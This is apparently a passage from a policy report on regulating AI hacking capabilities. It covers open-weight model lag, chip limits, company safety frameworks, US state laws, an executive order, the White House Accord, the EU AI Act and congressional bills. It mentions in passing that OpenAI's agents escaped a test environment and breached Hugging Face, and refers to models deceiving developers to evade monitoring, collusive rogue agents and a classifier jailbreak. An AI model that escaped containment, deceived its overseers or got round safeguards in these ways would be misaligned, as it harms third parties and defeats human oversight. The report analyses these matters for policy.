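| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
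| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, index of benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

AISI used the first three rows, which are from July, to estimate a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It trusted the results on short tasks more than those on simulated networks, because it had many short tasks and only a few networks. It made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

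Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on Epoch AI's cyber index. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so this estimate would put it level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Fasano and colleagues rated it higher, writing that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had now arrived.

The last row measures the time from Mythos 5's release in June to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights in November. In December, the AI Security Institute concluded that the gap had broadly held. On a small simulated company network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, only K3.1 Pro succeeded, once. These differences are too small to show that K3.1 Pro is better. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s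 Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Neither model could complete Zero Energy, the hardened network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved.

Even if the lag holds steady, the models people can download will keep getting more dangerous. Britain's NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027, when anyone could download a model that can solve Zero Energy. A mandate that covers only closed models could therefore keep a given ability from attackers for no longer than the lag.

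### Chip limits and distillation

The United States has tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to advanced chips. They had been renting such chips abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely lost access to rented chips abroad.

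That could widen the lag, unless other developers fill the gap. But Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training the model underlying K3, so hacking ability can improve a lot between major releases, although this training also needs chips. Chip limits could even encourage companies to publish weights, because a company that can't serve all its customers, as Moonshot couldn't in July, gains from letting others host its model.

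Distillation, or training on another model's answers, may also be keeping the lag short. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". According to Reuters, one US official considered this the main reason Chinese companies had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the companies called it one factor among several. Blocking distillation would widen the lag more if the official is right.

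Distillation might also explain why K3 was so much worse than American models at writing exploits, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested. A model that learns from another model's answers won't learn much about exploits if the other model refuses to write them. In that case, safeguards on closed models would slow down open ones too. This effect seems limited, though, since Moonshot traced much of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to its own training material.

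In October, China proposed its own rules, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model can do both, so the effect on Moonshot and Z.ai depends on how the final rules treat published weights.

### The case for openness

Some defenders can't send their code to an outside company, because it is secret or the law forbids it. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, adapt it to their systems and pay only for computing. Moonshot argues that this helps organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper, for attackers as well as defenders. In AISI's July tests, one run through The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far.

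Defenders in vetted access programmes can already use stronger closed models, so open weights matter most to those outside the programmes, such as small organisations and companies in countries that American developers don't serve. Independent researchers also need open weights, because some safety research requires looking inside a model. One of AISI's teams relies on them for this.

Openness also makes users less dependent on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point to the Fable 5 order, which cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning. They recommend that smaller countries keep open-weight models as a hedge, alongside guaranteed access to American ones. Nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, whether by a hospital or a criminal.

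According to Scientific American, Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned of "full AI communism" if open-weight models came to dominate, and called that prospect "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI would also lose customers if that happened. Woodward and Rogoyski found that open-weight models are a more capable hedge than people commonly assume, but also one more exposed to politics. The best ones now come from a handful of Chinese companies. A country that relies on them would keep its old copies, but might not get new ones if Beijing or the companies decided to stop the releases.

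## What governments require of developers now

As of December 2026, no American law requires a developer to put a particular safeguard, such as a classifier or an identity check, on a model. Three states have passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, while the federal government relies on voluntary agreements for testing and audits. The European Union requires developers who sell there to reduce the risks of their most capable models, and the European Commission can restrict a model's sale. Many of these rules build on plans that AI companies first wrote for themselves.

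### The companies' own frameworks

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised governments that they would decide in advance how much risk from their models was too much, and add protections as needed to keep the risk below that level (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Most leading developers have since published a plan, usually called a frontier safety framework.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how the early frameworks work. The developer tests a model during training, just before release, and after release. If the protections aren't good enough for the risk, the framework calls for a halt to development or release. The developer can rewrite the framework as it learns more.

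Companies set their cyber thresholds in different ways, and OpenAI bases its own on what a model can do. A model reaches its "High" level if it removes the main obstacles to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level above it also needs them during development. A Critical rating therefore doesn't rule out a release, as the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra showed.

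In its 2025 framework, Meta starts from possible disasters, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish, and then assesses how much its model would contribute to one. Anthropic's 2025 policy had formal thresholds for other dangers but listed hacking only as an ability to investigate further. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and not another's. Each company also writes its own thresholds and judges the results, even though it wants to sell the model.

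### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this system compulsory. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but the law sets few requirements for how strict the framework must be. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers.

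The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model would also have to contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight".

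Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a loss of control that kills or injures someone
- a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

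SB 53 would not require developers to report most of the known cyberattacks involving AI. The espionage campaign run through Claude Code took place before the law came into force, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report it anyway, because people approved the break-ins and nobody has reported deaths or billion-dollar losses. The Binance theft was far above the law's $1 billion threshold, but people seem to have directed it, so it probably wouldn't qualify either. The Hugging Face breach is less clear. Nobody was hurt, so whether it qualifies would depend on whether OpenAI's agents deceived the company in the sense the law means.

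A less prominent duty in SB 53 may do more about such tests. The largest developers must send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. The summaries give officials a chance to ask about containment before something goes wrong. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

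New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers reported in November that the state had opened registration for developers. The act has the same revenue threshold as SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than SB 53 allows. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York amended the act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, so developers will have to report the same rare events under both laws.

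Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An auditor can find that a company's monitoring doesn't work before anyone exploits the weakness, whereas an incident report comes afterwards.

Developers face legal risk from lawsuits as well as state reporting laws. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action accusing OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face breach. Such a suit doesn't require 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but plaintiffs can bring one only after an attack.

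### Executive Order 14409

The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a week before Fable 5 went on sale. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

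The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold and, if it does, give the government access for up to 30 days. The two sides can then choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to improve their security. Because the government's access comes before the partners' access, the public may have to wait more than 30 days.

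An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying he didn't want "to get in the way of" America's lead over China. PPC Land, a marketing news site, cited an adviser who attributed the delay to industry pushback, including from David Sacks, who later defended the order against Fable 5. Defense One (2026) described the final text as friendlier to business.

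Thirty days is probably enough to test a model and fix a specific problem, since Anthropic built its new classifier for Fable 5 in about two weeks. Thirty days gives defenders little time, though, to find and fix the flaws that a new model can exploit. The longer window might have helped them, but only if officials had used it to give them early access to the model.

The order would have required almost nothing of a developer whose model was misused. It doesn't mention monitoring accounts, banning attackers or warning victims. It tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which is unlikely to deter hackers working for a foreign state.

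Other parts of the order could help potential victims. It creates a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators work together to find vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. Faster fixes would help against systems like exploit_agent. But participation is voluntary, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that what companies share could later come out in court through subpoenas. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

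Outsiders know little about how the government has carried out the order. Some testing before release was already happening, and EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) mentions access agreements that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, made on 5 May. An official later said the new framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Trump in a coalition letter to publish the framework.

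The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Any such ban can't be complete, because the UK's AI Security Institute published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

If the tests were published, developers could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the tasks might give attackers ideas. Ropes & Gray objects that with classified tests, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. The framework lets them ask, but they can't plan around the answer or check it. The reasons for classifying the tests also don't explain why the terms on which companies take part have to be secret.

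### The charge of licensing by another name

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had still created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The post cited the removal of Fable 5, which was still offline at the time, and the government's request to limit GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also concluded that the government's separate steps add up to licensing, which it called a stark contradiction of the order.

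There may be no legal contradiction, because the clause limits only what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under export-control law. But a company deciding whether to join a voluntary programme cares more about what could happen if it refuses than about which law the government would use.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, read the same text as evidence that the administration had "little appetite to regulate" AI. That reading is fair, because the order gives officials no new power over developers. The critics, however, were describing how officials behaved in the weeks after Trump signed it, and on the evidence from June they were right about the pressure on American developers. But their two main examples come from that month, and the framework is unpublished, so it is hard to tell how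 officials have treated later models.

The practice lacks the protections that a licensing law would normally give developers, which are rules on what an applicant has to show, how long the decision can take and how to appeal.

Companies might also feel bound by the framework without any threat from the government. Ropes & Gray says that a voluntary scheme tends to become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect from a responsible company, when most of an industry joins it. After a serious attack, a victim's lawyers could ask why a developer had skipped a test that all its competitors took.

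### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

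- The company monitors each model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release, including its cybersecurity risks.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

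The companies also promised to stop their models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the pact to the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

The accord had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

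In the Claude Code campaign, only Anthropic could see the usage logs. An outside auditor could examine such logs and check why the company's monitoring hadn't caught the attack sooner. But under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board, and the published commitments don't require anyone to share the findings with the government, the victims or the public. The company also chooses its auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

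No authority can enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised developers for "tremendous self-policing". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies could reduce the risks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and the text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

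Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, and neither did the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models. Auditors should start work at the six signatories at least a year before Illinois requires any, and lawmakers could learn from that experience if the companies disclose what the auditors find.

### The European Union's duties and powers

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Because the threshold measures computing rather than hacking ability, the Commission can also apply the rules to models that needed less computing but have similar abilities.

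Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A developer whose model could do serious harm has to take effective measures against it, but the Act doesn't specifically require classifiers or identity checks. California's law mainly requires developers to state their plans and follow them.

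An accompanying code of practice explains how developers can comply. Following it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show compliance in another way. The code lists "cyber offence" as one of four risks that signatories always have to assess. This risk covers models that make it much easier to become an attacker or that greatly increase the damage an attacker can do, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities. Signatories still set many of their own thresholds, much as they do in their frameworks, but before release they have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and explain their reasoning to the regulator, the Commission.

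The code also sets shorter reporting deadlines for cyber incidents than for most others. Signatories have two days to report that a model may have contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Claude Code campaign would probably have counted as a serious breach, since the group got into several organisations and stole data. Unlike the American state laws, the code does not require mass casualties or an attack that runs without human oversight for an incident to count.

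The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had been able since 2 August to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission can request documents, examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation gives it serious and well-founded reasons to suspect a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If it had handled the Fable 5 bypass this way, Anthropic would have understood the problem better and had a chance to propose a fix. But the process would almost certainly have taken longer than the day or so the US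 government took.

The Act also covers open-weight models. It exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model carries systemic risk. The Commission could therefore ask a company such as Moonshot to reduce a model's hacking ability before offering it in Europe, and could restrict its sale there if the company refused. The Commission could not recall downloaded copies or keep the model from attackers outside Europe.

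The Commission hasn't yet used its strongest powers against a cyber-capable model. Its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may show whether it can also use them when a model attacks someone during a developer's own tests.

### What each regime covers

| Regime | What developers publish | Who tests or audits | What developers report | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The framework and often some test results | The company and outsiders it chooses | Whatever the company decides to disclose | The company |
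| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing | The government, if the developer agrees | Nothing compulsory | Nobody under the order, though the government has used export controls |
| White House Accord | A timetable for technical safety controls | An internal team and an outside auditor | Findings, to the company's own board | The company |
| State laws | A safety framework | The developer, plus yearly outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Nobody, but states can impose fines |
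| EU AI Act | A summary of training data, with most safety documents going to the Commission | The developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The Commission, within the EU |

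## Three bills in the US Congress to regulate frontier models

Three proposals in Congress would give the US government a clear legal power to block a dangerous model. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale, but the US government has so far relied on export controls and informal requests. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. The third proposal is a revised version of the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

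Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article for the AI policy publication Transformer. Each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ most on who tests the models, whether developers need permission before releasing them, and whether the government sets its own safety standards.

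### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan's bill has the longest history of the three. In June, she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On 23 July, the day the AI Kill Switch Act also appeared, they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the broader debate over AI policy had been shifting since the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April, most noticeably among Trump administration officials.

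The July version relied on private organisations that the Commerce Department would license. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that these organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. An outside auditor would then certify that the developer did follow it. This goes further than California's SB 53, under which a developer can comply by publishing a weak plan and keeping to it.

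A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules. The official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and decide how to license verifiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, also on LessWrong, pointed out that the Commerce Secretary could appoint this official without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. The July bill also never mentioned CAISI, so the new office might have had to rebuild CAISI's testing expertise.

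Developers would have had 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which the sponsors' summary defined as one of four things:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights or steals them
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

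California counts a theft of weights or a loss of control only if somebody is killed or injured. The July bill has no such requirement, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under it, because OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. The Claude Code campaign would probably not have had to be reported, because spies were misusing a model that Anthropic still controlled and the known damage was far from catastrophic.

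The July bill also provided for emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one a company used only internally. Such an order could have applied to the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover that model. According to Policy Gradients, Commerce would intervene only when a model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

Trahan's revised version keeps the independent verifiers and the power to block dangerous models but drops the July bill's override of some state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three current bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

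### The MONITOR Act

Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model. The bill is aimed at the most advanced and most dangerous AI development, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER.

The main difference between requiring approval and giving the government a power to block is what happens while officials are undecided. MONITOR requires approval, so a model stays off the market until officials grant it, and a short-staffed regulator would cause delays. Under FRONTIER, a model goes on sale unless the government blocks it, so a short-staffed regulator would let dangerous models through.

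Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That could be better for developers than the informal talks over GPT-5.6, provided the licensing rules include clear criteria, deadlines and appeals.

In September, Schiff had praised a slightly different idea. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and a law requiring every company to accept them. He cited researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" as a sign of what was coming.

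### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills.

Its sponsors had the summer's test incidents in mind. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". According to the press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would also include civil penalties, incident reporting and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs called the bill "a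 floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Maloy, the only Republican among the sponsors, stressed that Utah and other states could add their own safeguards.

Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Hugging Face breach fits that description well, because nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to attack another company. Liability for deliberate misuse is less clear. The spies who used Claude Code intended the break-ins and Anthropic did not, so a victim's claim would depend on whether the user's or the developer's intention counted.

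CAISI could also require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. A limit on capability growth would be difficult to apply to hacking alone, because much of a model's hacking ability seems to come with general programming skill, as Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data suggested.

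The slow start may be the bill's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. At the doubling rate that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about 14 times longer in those 18 months.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's controls,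 or "a cyberattack".

Independent evaluators would periodically assess the developers and their models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found one of the listed risks to be imminent would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government would then have to prove its case in court before it could block the model.

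Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act. He thought it would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now, and attributed this to Anthropic's business interests. Anthropic replied that the bill followed proposals it had advocated publicly since June. New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), an AFP report, quotes a spokesperson saying the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain "a robust security program". The company agreed to rewrite the part that would override some state laws, calling it "not precise enough".

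The draft is weaker than FRONTIER in at least one way, because its evaluators are unlicensed and so can't lose a licence for going easy on a client. Its threshold for blocking a model is also very high. Among the best-known attacks involving AI, only the Binance theft caused more than $1 billion in losses. It is less certain whether the draft would make models harder to stop than they are now. The government took Fable 5 offline in a day without going to court, but it used export rules that several lawyers doubt apply to AI models. The draft would also make testing compulsory, which no federal law does today. Still, a company that had just lost its best product for more than two weeks had an obvious commercial reason to want a high threshold and a role for the courts.

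| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the company | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay |
| Approval before release | Required | Not required | Models must meet federal standards | Not required |
| When the government can block a model | When it withholds approval or finds the model dangerous | When it finds the model dangerous (July version: imminent catastrophic risk) | When the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous | When a court accepts that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
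| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force | Some overridden, with the wording under revision |

### A test result and a jailbreak

To see how differently the proposals would work, suppose a new model completes a simulated attack on a company network during testing. Its developer adds classifiers and starts selling it. A week later, a researcher finds a narrow jailbreak that gets the model to write one kind of exploit.

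MONITOR would have the clearest effect before release, because the developer couldn't sell the model without approval. A verifier would test the model, and officials would have to decide whether its classifiers made it safe enough. They couldn't judge that from the simulation alone, since testers often switch off safeguards for such exercises.

Under FRONTIER, the developer could go ahead unless the government intervened. Under the July rules, the effect of the test result would depend mainly on the developer's own framework. If the developer had committed in the framework to extra protections for a model this capable, the auditor would check that it had added them. If it had made no such commitment, the verifier would have to decide whether the omission made the framework inadequate. The developer would not have to report the result as an incident, because the model had only done what its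 testers asked.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would see the result first-hand, possibly before the developer's staff could use the model in their work. What happened next would depend on federal standards that officials would write only after the bill passed. Until those standards took effect, the Commerce Secretary could use only the emergency power, and one completed simulation would be weak evidence of an immediate danger. Under Anthropic's draft, the same result would probably not lead to any action, because breaking into one simulated company doesn't show that a billion-dollar attack is imminent.

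The jailbreak a week later would be less likely to trigger government action. It is not among the four kinds of incident that the July FRONTIER Act requires developers to report, so the developer could fix it without telling anyone unless its own framework required a report. It would also fall well short of an imminent catastrophe. The dispute over Fable 5 began with a similar bypass, and to meet that standard the government would have needed evidence of danger that it never made public.

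The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could help here even without issuing an order, because they would already know the model and could check whether weaker models produce the same exploit. That check provided the most useful evidence in June. If a criminal used the jailbreak first, the victim might try to sue the developer, and would face the same question about whose intention counts.

MONITOR would need a rule for when to reopen an approval. People often find narrow jailbreaks, so a system that suspended a model after each one would make AI services too unreliable for businesses. But the regulator would have to act quickly on a universal jailbreak. Hashim and colleagues do not describe such a rule in Schiff's bill. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is developing with other companies might be a basis for one.

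### Support and opposition

OpenAI supports compulsory testing but has not endorsed licensing. Its June proposal would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release but would not let it block them. A commentary on the proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), warns that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. OpenAI also accepted liability for severe harms with no "blanket safe harbor", or general exemption, but the institute notes that the proposal states this only as a single principle. The SAFE AI Act would turn a similar idea into law. In early December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

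Schiff wrote in September that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", but that doesn't show which bill they would accept. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected to the audits in the June draft. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, told the Washington Examiner in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the audits could put "trade secrets and private records" at risk. The SAFE AI Act will probably face a stronger version of this objection, because evaluators working inside a company would see more of its secrets than a visiting auditor would.

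Some groups that want regulation to keep pace with the technology support independent verification. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" would work better than fixed rules. Verifiers could compete by being lenient, because developers are their customers. Requiring verifiers to hold a licence that the government can withdraw reduces this risk. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government testing might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

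The sharpest disagreement has been over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that its sweeping override of state AI laws would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, also opposed the override. Some of the legislation's supporters wanted it. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the July bill, praised its uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte.

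### Prospects

None of the bills is likely to become law before this Congress ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July FRONTIER Act as still in the two House committees that received it the day it was introduced. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still asking for comments on their draft.

Democrats will then control Congress, which helps all three bills, but Trump could veto any of them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, a Republican who has not formally joined her revised bill.

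Some Republicans are open to new rules. Brett Guthrie, who chairs one of the two committees holding the July FRONTIER Act, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act, argued in Transformer that his party should address voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

Senate negotiators have been working on a different compromise. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, requiring them to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. It would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their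 choosing before the new Congress met. One candidate was a bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but a deal on it still seemed far off.

Whether federal law should override state AI safety laws will probably be central to any compromise. The Trump administration spent months trying to block them before Mythos Preview changed the debate, and developers would find one set of rules easier to follow than fifty. Trahan, Schiff and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have all left an override out of their bills. Adding it back might win Republican votes, but safety advocates would have reason to oppose a federal law that replaced stronger state rules, such as the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

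## Would mandatory safeguards reduce attacks?

A law requiring safeguards can reduce attacks only if developers protect their models better than they otherwise would, and if attackers can't easily get the same help elsewhere. No government has enforced such a law long enough to measure its effect on hacking. The arguments therefore rely on companies' incentives, tests of existing safeguards and how attackers have behaved so far.

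### Who pays for an attack

When criminals use a model to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the harm, while the model's developer may lose little. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure, because the price of a product doesn't reflect the harm it does to others.

Suppose a hypothetical safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents $50 million in damage. Without it, the developer would lose only $2 million to lawsuits and departing customers. Adding the safeguard would leave society $40 million better off but the developer $8 million worse off, so a company that cared only about profit would leave it out. A large enough fine for omitting the safeguard would change that decision.

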